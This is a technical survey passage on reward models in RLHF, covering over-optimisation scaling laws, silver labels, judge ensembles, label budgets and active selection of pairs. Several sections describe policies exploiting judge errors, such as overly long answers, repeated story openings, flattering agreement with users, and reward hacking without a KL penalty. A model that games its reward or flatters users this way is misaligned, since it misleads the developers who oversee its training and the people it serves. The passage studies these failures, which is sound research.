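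In DICE, the policy writes new responses that nobody has labelled, so there are no hidden true labels to compare with. Chen and colleagues report that DICE was competitive with separate judges trained on the same gold data. That is encouraging for developers who want to avoid training a second model, but the comparison doesn't measure how much better the policy would be with gold labels on the new pairs.

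### Hidden pairs do not react to the judge

In SSRM, the hidden pairs come from the same datasets as the gold ones. The judge therefore labels familiar kinds of responses, which makes its guesses more accurate and its confidence more reliable than they might be on other data. This is a fair test for a developer who has a large pool of existing pairs and can afford to label only some of them. Labeling fresh responses during policy training is harder, because those responses gradually become less like the gold pairs.

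Xu and colleagues showed part of this problem by varying which language models wrote the unlabelled responses. They first flipped 20% of the gold labels to leave room for improvement. When the unlabelled responses came from the same models as the gold pairs, silver labels raised accuracy by 3.21 points. The gain fell to 2.14 points when half the responses came from models absent from the gold pairs, and to 0.66 points when all of them did. Most of the gain disappeared even though both groups of models answered the same kinds of prompt.

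Even this test used a fixed set of responses. During policy training, the responses change because of the judge's labels, and a confidence threshold can make the effect worse. Suppose a judge wrongly adds 0.002 to a response's score for each extra character. If two equally good responses differ by 500 characters, the judge assigns a probability of 0.73 that the longer one is better, and a threshold of 0.8 discards the label. At a difference of 1,000 characters, the probability is 0.88 and the label passes. A policy whose responses vary more in length would therefore have more of these wrong labels pass the threshold, while the judge's accuracy on the hidden pairs stayed the same.

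## Scaling experiments: how far a policy can be optimised against a judge

When a policy trains on a judge's labels, its responses move towards whatever the judge overrates. This does little harm early in training, because most of what the judge rewards is also what the gold source prefers. Later, the judge's score may keep rising while the gold reward stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Lambert considers it unavoidable when the reward comes from a learned model, so a developer needs to know how far training can go before it starts.

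Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimised against a judge. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. The label always favoured the response with the higher gold score. They trained judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each judge, and scored the policy's responses with the gold model throughout optimisation.

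They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged: it writes $n$ responses and the judge picks the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. The unit is the nat, since the logarithm is natural.

One prompt in these experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten responses to choose from, a small judge picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, and the judge's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, the gold score was back up to 0.55. Single prompts vary like this, and the clean pattern appears in averages over many prompts.

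### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues describe the average gold reward $R$ in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the judge and the method. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the judge's errors reduce it. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ in the best-of-n formula, gold reward peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4 and returns to its starting level when the divergence is 16.

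Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it still predicted the gold reward well. The PPO formula has less support, and they note that it probably fails close to the starting policy.

Random noise in the judge's scores can't explain the fall. Suppose the judge's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of judge score then brings, on average,

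$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

points of gold reward. If the two variances are equal, half of each point is real. Gold reward rises more slowly than the judge's score but never falls. A fall needs something else, such as a rule that worked on the judge's training pairs and fails on the responses the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues think this is the main cause of the falls they measured.

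### Judge size, data size and policy size

Larger judges led to higher peaks in gold reward, and the coefficients changed smoothly with judge size. More gold labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, judges of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data barely helped. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, which fell to 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger judges needed about as much data as smaller ones to do better than guessing, and mention that some of their other results contradicted this.

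A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a higher gold reward. But gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, so the larger policy was no quicker to exploit the judge.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judge size with newer models and online DPO. Their policies wrote stories, and the gold source was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. They rated policies on the Elo scale from chess, where a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of comparisons. A policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at 1,488 with a judge of the same size, 1,549 with a judge of 8 billion and 1,719 with one of 14 billion. It can therefore be worth making the judge larger than the policy.

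Those judges gave their verdict directly. Raychev and colleagues also trained judges that reasoned before answering, which were more accurate on fixed test pairs at every size. But policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight comparisons. One reasoning judge, saved partway through its training at 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge at 82.3%.

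The gold model also answered directly and came from the same model family, so it may have shared the direct judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare the two kinds of policy, it preferred the policies trained with direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases, so it is unclear which judges led to better stories. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so reasoning itself may not have caused the difference.

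### A ceiling set by the gold labels

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the number of gold labels affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of gold comparisons and $K$ is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows.

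They derive this from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. A prompt makes each response usable with probability $p$, the overlap parameter. A high $p$ means that comparisons made for some prompts are also useful for others. The gold source compares $M$ pairs, chosen without knowing the rewards. The policy sees the labels and picks a usable response, while the starting policy picks without any information about rewards and earns $\mu$ on average. If $\Delta$ is the policy's average gain over the starting policy, then

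$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof treats divergence and data separately.

**Divergence.** The starting policy's choices are unrelated to the rewards, so its reward is like a random draw from the normal distribution. To earn more, the policy has to favour responses that happen to have high rewards, and this moves it away from the starting policy. A standard inequality limits how much it can gain for a given divergence. For any positive number $t$,

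$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2s^2}{2}$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/s$, which makes the limit as tight as possible, gives $\Delta \le s\sqrt{2K}$.

**Data.** $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different responses, of which at most $2pM$ on average are usable for a given prompt. The labels contain no information about the other responses, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than the best usable response that appears in a comparison. Let $Z$ be that response's reward above $\mu$, or zero if it is below $\mu$ or there is no such response. Adding up the contributions of all the compared responses gives

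$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2s^2/2}$$

Because $e^{t\mathbb{E}[Z]}$ is never larger than $\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$, taking logarithms gives

$$t\,\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \log(1+2pM) + \frac{t^2s^2}{2}$$

This has the same form as the divergence inequality, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so it gives $\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The policy has to satisfy both limits, so the formula contains a minimum.

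The data limit would hold even if every comparison revealed the exact rewards of both responses, so a policy trained on noisy labels can't exceed it. Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large $M$ and $K$, a policy can come within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the limit. To do this, the gold source compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which ranks them all, and the policy picks the best usable one.

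### More labels, more divergence

If $p = 1$ and the divergence budget is large enough not to matter, the ceiling is $3.77s$ with 600 gold comparisons and $5.16s$ with 300,000. Using 500 times as many labels therefore raises the ceiling by a factor of about 1.4. This assumes that the gain is proportional to the formula, with no intercept.

The formula also suggests how to set the divergence budget. The two limits are equal when

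$$K = \log(1+2pM)$$

A smaller budget keeps the policy from using all the information in the labels, while a larger one gives it more room to exploit the judge's errors without raising the ceiling. The budget should therefore grow with $\log M$. In the example, it would rise from 7.1 to 13.3 nats, at about 0.7 nats for each doubling of the gold labels. In best-of-n sampling, the divergence is close to $\log n - 1$, so a developer who doubles the gold labels can roughly double the number of responses the judge chooses from.

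In the theorem, average gold reward levels off once $K$ passes this point, but doesn't fall. The judge in the proof gives each response its expected gold reward, given the labels, so optimising harder against it can't lower the average gold reward. Real judges have systematic errors that the proof leaves out, and these errors create the risk that gold reward falls.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a public 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold source. They took 1,000 prompts from users of LMArena, a chatbot comparison site, and had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 responses to each. Pairing these gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each judge then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the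 team recorded the highest average gold reward the judge reached at any number of responses.

For the smallest judge, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit was nearly as good for the larger judges, at 98.9% and 97.2%. Exponential tilting, which gives more weight to higher-scoring responses instead of always picking the top one, gave similar results.

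This is good evidence that the benefit of extra gold labels shrinks quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest judge, a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, and ten points can't separate two curves this similar over this range. For the larger judges, statistical tests did favour $\sqrt{\log M}$. The fitted lines also have a free intercept, so the measured gain need not rise by the factor of 1.4 in the example.

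The datasets with more comparisons also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the gain may come from the variety of prompts. A developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts might see a different curve.

Aouad and colleagues then added noise by drawing the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. The formula still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation for the two smaller judges, though $\log M$ did slightly better for the smallest. By the $n(2q-1)^2$ formula from the theory section, 300,000 labels with this error rate are equivalent to about 32,000 clean ones, which lowers $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 9%. If the formula is right, random errors matter little in a dataset this large.

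### What the ceiling means for silver labels

Aouad and colleagues tested only gold labels, but their proof suggests that adding silver labels would not raise the ceiling. A judge computes its silver labels from the same $M$ gold comparisons that set the ceiling. In the model, a silver label on two new responses therefore adds no information about their rewards, and their expected reward stays at $\mu$. Adding 64,000 silver labels to 4,000 gold ones leaves $M$ at 4,000. Even if every silver label counted as gold, the predicted ceiling would rise by only about 15% with $p = 1$.

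Silver labels may still help a policy get closer to the best performance the gold labels could support. In the D2PO experiments, reusing the gold pairs soon stopped helping, so a policy trained on them alone probably falls well short of that level.

### What the model leaves out

The formula's largest omission is knowledge from pretraining. With no gold comparisons, it gives a ceiling of zero, yet a prompted LLM judge can often pick the better response without any. The same problem appears in the test, where all the evaluation prompts were new. No response to them had appeared in a gold comparison, so the formula, taken literally, predicts no gain. The judges succeeded because they could generalise to responses they hadn't seen. The overlap parameter stands in for this ability, but Aouad and colleagues don't estimate it. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting how gains grow than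 for predicting their size, and a judge with better pretraining could exceed the ceiling calculated here.

The model also assumes that the pairs are chosen before any labels arrive. In its simplest version, with exact labels and $p = 1$, choosing pairs as the labels come in would help a little. With $M$ comparisons, a knockout tournament finds the best of $M+1$ responses, while comparing every pair finds the best of only about $\sqrt{2M}$. For large $M$, the tournament's expected gain is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt2$. Online collection may help more in practice, because it also gives the judge examples of the current policy's responses.

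The test involved no policy training and no human labels. Best-of-n and tilting both choose among responses from the starting model, whereas training can produce responses that this model would almost never write. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. A KL budget set for one method, such as 10 nats, therefore can't be carried over to the other, even if the budget should grow with $\log M$ for both. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences, policy training and adaptive collection as next steps.

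### The errors that policies exploit

Length is the best-known example. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that the direction of the error depends on what the judge learned to reward. Policies trained against a judge of summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, while policies trained against a judge of factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

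Judges can also overrate a style. Eisenstein and colleagues' chat policies overused formulaic answer formats. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy opened with the same line. A judge that compares two responses to one prompt can't detect an opening repeated across prompts. The gold model worked the same way, so the gold reward didn't reveal the repetition either.

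Agreement with the user is harder to classify. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues described in the theory section, judges easily learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement. If people tend to choose answers that match their own views, a judge will probably learn this preference too, and the policy will flatter users. But the judge would be reproducing the gold labels correctly. Gao and colleagues point out that their design can't detect this kind of failure, because it compares the judge with the labels, not the labels with what people really want.

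### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Combining several judges should cancel some of their errors if they make different ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports this in experiments that use a gold model instead of people. Eisenstein and colleagues tested combining judges on human preference data, and their results show why it works and where it fails.

Researchers trained 25 judges for each task, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs from each. The judges were almost equally accurate on pairs of responses similar to their training data. But when two judges from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time. An ensemble of five judges gave better policies than a single judge, and it worked best when the five came from different pretraining runs. Such an ensemble is expensive because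 it requires several pretraining runs, whereas a developer would normally start every judge from the same pretrained model.

The length and format problems remained because all the judges in an ensemble made the same mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure on school maths problems. The reward was smoother with several models as judges than with one, but late in training the reward kept rising while the policy's true accuracy fell.

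A more cautious option is to use the lowest score in the ensemble. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that this prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one judge doesn't overrate the response, but that it can be too strict and limit how much the policy improves. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the lowest score worked less well than the average, the median or the average minus one standard deviation. Using the lowest score also doesn't protect against a bias that every judge shares.

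*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes how to make a single judge pessimistic through extra training. With an ordinary judge, PPO without a KL penalty led to reward hacking. With the pessimistic judge, the policy moved far from its starting point without the penalty, yet did better than with it. This suggests that better scoring by the judge can partly replace a limit on divergence, although the evidence comes from the paper that proposes the method.

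### Limits on divergence

A KL penalty keeps the policy near responses that the judge can score reliably, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that with a tighter limit, the policy still maximises the same flawed reward, only over a smaller set of options.

Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with and without a KL penalty had the same gold reward at a given KL divergence. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

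A limit can also be too strict. Raychev and colleagues varied $\beta$, which controls how closely DPO keeps the policy to the reference. The peak gold rating was about 378 with $\beta$ at 0.1 and 1,122 with $\beta$ at 0.002, the smallest value they tried. Policies trained with a high $\beta$ had barely moved from the reference, so they had little chance to improve or over-optimise. In a longer run, the gold rating with $\beta$ at 0.002 might have peaked and then fallen.

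### Updating the judge

D2PO's static judges lost accuracy as the policy changed, and the most direct remedy is to buy new gold labels on current responses. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to predict the benefit. If the developer retrains the judge in each of $k$ rounds and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward rises by

$$b\,d\log k$$

Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,bd$, while going from three to four adds only $0.29\,bd$.

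Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models, using a gold model to label responses to 1,000 prompts each time. Over-optimisation shrank as the judge improved, but some remained after four rounds. Most versions of the method gained little after the third round, in line with the prediction. Training each new judge on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting from the original policy in each round was reliable, while a policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

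*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reweights the old gold pairs towards current responses, which is cheaper because it needs no new labels. In one summarisation test, the full method beat the reference summaries 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for ordinary PPO.

Much of this gain may come from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the reweighting. After each stage, the method also makes the latest policy the new reference for the penalty. That change alone, with the original judge, raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two thirds of the full improvement. The weights were also very mild. To stop a few pairs from dominating, the team raised each probability ratio to the power of 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times more likely counted at most 1.4% more. Each of these results comes from a single run, so the split between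 the two causes is uncertain.

The same experiments included a method that retrains the judge on silver labels for the current policy's responses. It did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons. On summarisation with the smallest model, its win rate averaged 57.1%, against 62.9% for PPO, and varied much more between runs. The team found no public code for the method and wrote its own version, so the original might do better. But the result supports Singhal and colleagues' decision to keep silver labels out of the judge's training.

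## Budget studies: how many gold labels to buy and where to spend them

Retraining a judge on the policy's current responses takes new gold labels, so a developer who plans to do this can't spend the whole gold budget at the start. How much to hold back depends partly on prices. If a gold label costs $c_g$ and a silver label costs $c_s$, then $n_g$ gold labels and $n_s$ silver labels cost

$$B = c_g\,n_g + c_s\,n_s$$

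The price of a gold label depends mainly on its source. Singhal and colleagues paid 12 cents for each gold label from GPT-4. People cost at least a hundred times as much as a large model, by Lambert's figures. Experts can raise the cost further because a label often needs more than one opinion. Lv and colleagues needed nearly 17,000 expert judgements for their 5,651 gold labels. For a silver label from a small trained judge, the only expense is the computing time to generate two responses and score them.

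### An illustrative budget

Suppose, using invented prices, that a developer has $20,000 and pays $5 for a gold label and a tenth of a cent for a silver one. The whole budget would buy 4,000 gold labels. Adding 64,000 silver labels would cost $64, about the price of 13 gold labels, and adding 640,000 would cost $640, the price of 128 gold labels.

A prompted LLM judge changes the sums. If its labels cost a hundredth of the human price, or 5 cents each, 64,000 of them cost as much as 640 gold labels, and the developer has to think about how many to buy. With a small trained judge, silver labels are almost free, so the real choice is how to divide the gold ones. One possible split is:

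| Purpose | Labels | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| First training of the judge | 2,000 gold | 10,000 |
| Four updates during policy training | 1,600 gold | 8,000 |
| Held-out check of the judge | 387 gold | 1,935 |
| Training the policy | 64,000 silver | 64 |

Gao and colleagues found that judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. That is a reason to start with about 2,000, though newer pretrained models may need fewer. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, most versions of the method gained little after the third round of updates, so running more than four rounds may not be worthwhile.

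The gold labels in the held-out check don't train anything, but without them the developer can't estimate how many clean labels the silver labels are equivalent to. If the judge is right on 75% of 387 held-out pairs, its true accuracy probably lies between about 71% and 79%. The 64,000 silver labels are then equivalent to between 11,000 and 22,000 clean ones by the $n(2q-1)^2$ formula. Spreading the 387 labels over four checks would widen the margin of error to nearly 9 points each time, too wide to detect a fall from 75% to 70%.

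A cheaper way to track the judge's accuracy is to test it on each batch of 400 update labels before training on them. This only works if the developer picked the pairs at random. If they picked the pairs that were hardest for the judge, its accuracy on them will be lower than its overall accuracy.

The studies below measure budgets in labels rather than money. Their labels came from reward models, simulations and existing datasets, and none reports paying people for new ones.

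### Updating the judge and policy as labels arrive

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that spreading gold labels across training greatly reduces the number needed. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. With fewer than 20,000 gold labels, their method matched the performance of an offline method that used 200,000. By their account, earlier work on choosing informative comparisons achieved gains of two to five times.

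A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback and much larger than the policy, labeled the preferences in place of people. For each pair of responses, the team converted the model's two scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and used it to sample the winner, so the labels contained some noise, as human labels do. The same reward model also evaluated each policy by comparing its responses with the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts.

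They compared four methods:

- **Offline** training collects all its labels on the starting policy's responses, trains the judge once, and then trains the policy against it.
- **Periodic** training collects 25,600 labels at a time. After each batch, it retrains the judge on all the labels so far and the policy from its starting point, and the new policy writes the next batch of pairs.
- **Online** training updates the judge and the policy after every 64 labels.
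- **Information-directed exploration** is online training that also chooses which pairs to label.

The offline policy still trains on its own fresh responses, so this baseline is closer to D2PO's static judge than to offline DPO. The tenfold saving therefore comes from improving the judge during training and choosing its labels well, in addition to any gain from fresh responses.

In each round of online training, the policy generates 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the gold source compares two of the responses to each prompt. The judge trains on these 64 labels. The policy then trains on the judge's probabilities for the labelled pair and for the pair of responses with the highest and lowest scores. It then generates 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts and trains on two judged pairs per prompt, without gold labels. The policy therefore trains on four judged pairs for every gold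 label, compared with 16 in most of the D2PO runs, and it never trains on a gold label directly.

The best method the team could find for updating the policy directly from gold labels, without a judge, improved somewhat on offline training but was not competitive with online training that used a judge. This agrees with the D2PO experiments, though the team worked at a much larger scale and with noisy labels.

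A second component stops training from collapsing. If the judge gives probability $p$ that response $y$ beats the other response, the policy's update is proportional to

$$\left(p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

minus a penalty for moving away from a running average of the policy's own recent parameters. Each pair appears in both orders. At $p = 0.69$ and $\epsilon = 0$, the better response gets a push of $+0.19$ and the worse one a push of $-0.19$. The small constant $\epsilon$, which the team calls an affirmative nudge, makes the upward push slightly stronger and the downward push slightly weaker.

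Without the nudge, performance rose and then fell sharply. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate avoided the worst of the fall, but both gave worse results than the nudge. The paper does not explain why the nudge helps. One plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a bad response must raise the probability of something else, which may be worse, whereas the nudge favours responses the policy already writes.

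The last component measures the judge's uncertainty. It consists of 100 small networks added to the judge, which increase its size by well under 5%. Each network combines a fixed random function with a part trained on the gold labels, so the networks tend to agree on responses like those in the labelled data and disagree on others. From the 120 possible pairs among 16 responses, the method requests a gold label for the pair on which the networks' predicted probabilities vary most.

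This differs from D2PO's rule of labelling the pairs with the closest scores. If all the networks give a pair a probability of 0.5, they all rate the responses as equally good, and the judge would learn little from a label. If half give 0.2 and half give 0.8, the average is still 0.5, but a label would show which half is closer to the truth. In one of the team's examples, the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The method's least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and its most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

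Information-directed exploration did best of the four. Its judge also had a more complex final layer than the others, but the team found that this layer didn't help the other methods, so the choice of pairs probably explains the difference.

### The tenfold gain and the thousandfold projection

The tenfold saving is a measurement. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving, with 1 million labels doing the work of 1 billion. To get this figure, they fitted the win rates of each method with the curve

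$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants, and extended both curves. They had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the offline curve runs to 5,000 times the largest budget they could test.

Small errors in the fit matter a lot at that distance. If $b_1$ is the exponent for the new method and $b_2$ the exponent for offline training, the saving is proportional to $n^{b_1/b_2-1}$. A saving of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies that $b_1/b_2$ is about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.5, the saving at a million labels would be about 70. The curve also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. With a static judge that has seen only the starting policy's responses, offline training may level off well before that, and then no number of offline labels would match the new method.

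The tenfold figure has limits too. The same reward model supplied the labels and measured the win rates, so a language model can raise its win rate by learning the reward model's quirks. The paper also says it doesn't give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

For a developer who buys labels from people, the timetable may be a bigger obstacle. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and each has to finish before the next begins. Periodic training is closer to what a vendor can deliver, and it did much better than offline training overall. But its first update came after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 it did not yet differ from offline training. Asghari and colleagues say that shorter intervals work better, but they tested only one. A developer who receives labels in six weekly deliveries can't tell from these experiments how much of the tenfold saving to expect.

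### Is deliberate exploration necessary?

Greedy collection means labelling whatever pairs the current policy writes, without looking for responses the judge is unsure about. The online method above is greedy. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) argues that greedy collection is enough to learn which response is best.

Earlier theory mostly asked how fast the policy approaches its ideal probabilities for every response. Kang asks only how much reward is lost by picking the response that the judge ranks first:

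$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[r^*(x, a^*(x)) - r^*(x, \hat a(x))\big]$$

Here $r^*$ is the gold reward, $a^*(x)$ is the truly best response to prompt $x$, and $\hat a(x)$ is the response the judge ranks highest. Kang proves that this loss falls exponentially with the number of gold comparisons. The number needed to bring it below $\varepsilon$ therefore grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $1/\varepsilon$ for the older measure. With greedy online collection, the total loss over all rounds stays below a fixed limit, however long training lasts.

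The exponential rate depends on a gap between the best response and the rest. If the gold source picks the better of two responses 60% of the time, the chance that the worse one has won more often after 500 comparisons is at most $e^{-2 \times 500 \times 0.1^2}$, or about 1 in 22,000. If it picks the better one only 51% of the time, the same guarantee takes 50,000 comparisons. Kang assumes that on every prompt, the best response leads every alternative the starting policy could write by at least some minimum amount.

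Language models easily break this assumption because they can write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Kang intends the assumption for cases where users can reliably notice the difference between answers. Breaking it may do little harm, since choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal answers barely lowers quality.

A more serious problem is that an exponential rate can still be very slow. The proof relies on the online policy never making a response too much rarer than it was under the starting policy. If judge scores lie between $-4$ and $4$ and the KL penalty weight is 1, a response can become up to $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, times rarer. The guarantee still holds, but the judge could take a very long time to learn about such a response. The proof also requires that the judge can represent the gold reward exactly.

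Kang's theorem gives offline collection the same exponential rate, yet in Asghari and colleagues' experiments offline collection needed over ten times as many labels as their best method. The results are compatible because the theorem describes what happens with enough labels but doesn't establish how many are needed. That number matters more to a developer with a fixed gold budget, and on that measure the experiments favour deliberate exploration.

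### Choosing uncertain pairs

The simplest way to choose which pairs to label is uncertainty sampling. The developer labels the pairs for which the judge's probability $p$ is closest to one half. These are also the pairs with the largest $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.09 at $p = 0.9$.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested this idea in a simulation with 100 items. Each item had a hidden value, and a formula decided every comparison, with more ties and upsets between items of similar value. Its best method, Swiss InfoGain, runs in rounds, like a chess tournament, and in each round pairs items whose result is hard to predict from the results so far.

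Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing needed more than 17,500, about seven times as many, to estimate the hidden values better. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Swiss InfoGain beat an exhaustive comparison of all 4,950 pairs with a ninth of the data, which suggests an even larger saving. But the two experiments give different figures for how many comparisons Swiss InfoGain needs, so the sevenfold saving seems the safer estimate.

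We can't infer much from either figure about training a judge for a language model. The simulated items have no content, so each comparison gives direct information about only two of them, and the method has to compare the same items many times, whereas a judge uses the text and applies what it learns to new responses. The simulation involved no language model, and Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present the method as a way to collect better data for a judge, not as a replacement for one.

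Experiments with language models give conflicting results on whether it helps to choose the most uncertain pairs. In D2PO, this generally worked no better than choosing at random, while Asghari and colleagues found a clear benefit. D2PO chose the pairs with the closest scores, which can't distinguish a real tie from a pair the judge hasn't learned to compare. It also had fewer pairs to choose from, picking two from 32, while Asghari and colleagues picked one from 120 for every prompt.

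Buying gold labels for pairs the judge is unsure about might help less when the labellers are human. People are less consistent on close pairs, as the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed, so if the judge is unsure because the responses are close, the human label will often be noisy too. The simulator in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* was also less consistent on close pairs, so this noise doesn't necessarily remove the whole gain.

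### Sending people the probable mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a different rule. They have an LLM judge label everything, then pay people to check the labels that look wrong. The method works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A smaller judge trains on those labels.
3. The method ranks all the pairs by how strongly the trained judge agrees with the label, measured as the labelled winner's score minus the loser's.
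4. It keeps the labels with strong agreement and reverses those with equally strong disagreement. People label pairs from the remaining part of the disagreement region.
5. A new judge trains on the kept labels and the human ones, with each human label repeated four times.

A judge can disagree with some of the labels it trained on because it learns the pattern most of them follow. If GPT-4o labels the easy pairs correctly, its wrong labels on other pairs will often contradict the pattern the judge learned from the easy ones.

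Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 chat comparisons from Anthropic, and TL;DR, which has 93,000 comparisons between summaries of forum posts. They ran the rounds on a quarter of each dataset, then used the final judge to label the whole dataset. People labelled about 9,700 pairs (6%) in HH-RLHF and about 6,500 (7%) in TL;DR. The judge's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR.

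They then trained a policy with 3 billion parameters on each set of labels, using DPO. The table gives its win rate against the model from before preference training, in percent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the evaluator:

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
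| Human labels on every pair | 55.7 | 60.2 |

RLTHF beat full human labeling by just over 2 points on both datasets. With 4,000 test prompts, chance typically moves each win rate by almost a point, so these leads are only suggestive. On HH-RLHF, its 5.6-point lead over human labels on randomly chosen pairs is more convincing.

However, Xu and colleagues used a reward model to change some of the human labels in this experiment. They trained it on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that differed from its prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, and they treated the resulting labels as ground truth in all their experiments. They did this because both datasets contain many labelling errors, and DPO did produce better policies with the modified labels than with the originals.

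The reversal makes the task easier because it removes the labels that are hardest for a reward model to learn. It also required a complete set of human labels, so a developer who buys only 6% of the labels couldn't repeat it. Xu and colleagues note that human errors tend to fall among the hard pairs, which RLTHF sends to people, so the errors would spread through later rounds. The 6% figure therefore applies when the people checking the labels agree with a reward model, and the method could need considerably more labels with ordinary annotators.

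The ablations are useful even so. They started from the cheaper GPT-4o mini and measured the judge's accuracy after five rounds:

| Version | HH-RLHF (%) | TL;DR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| No human labels | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Human labels, but no repetition and no filtering of doubtful labels | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Full method | 87.7 | 83.7 |

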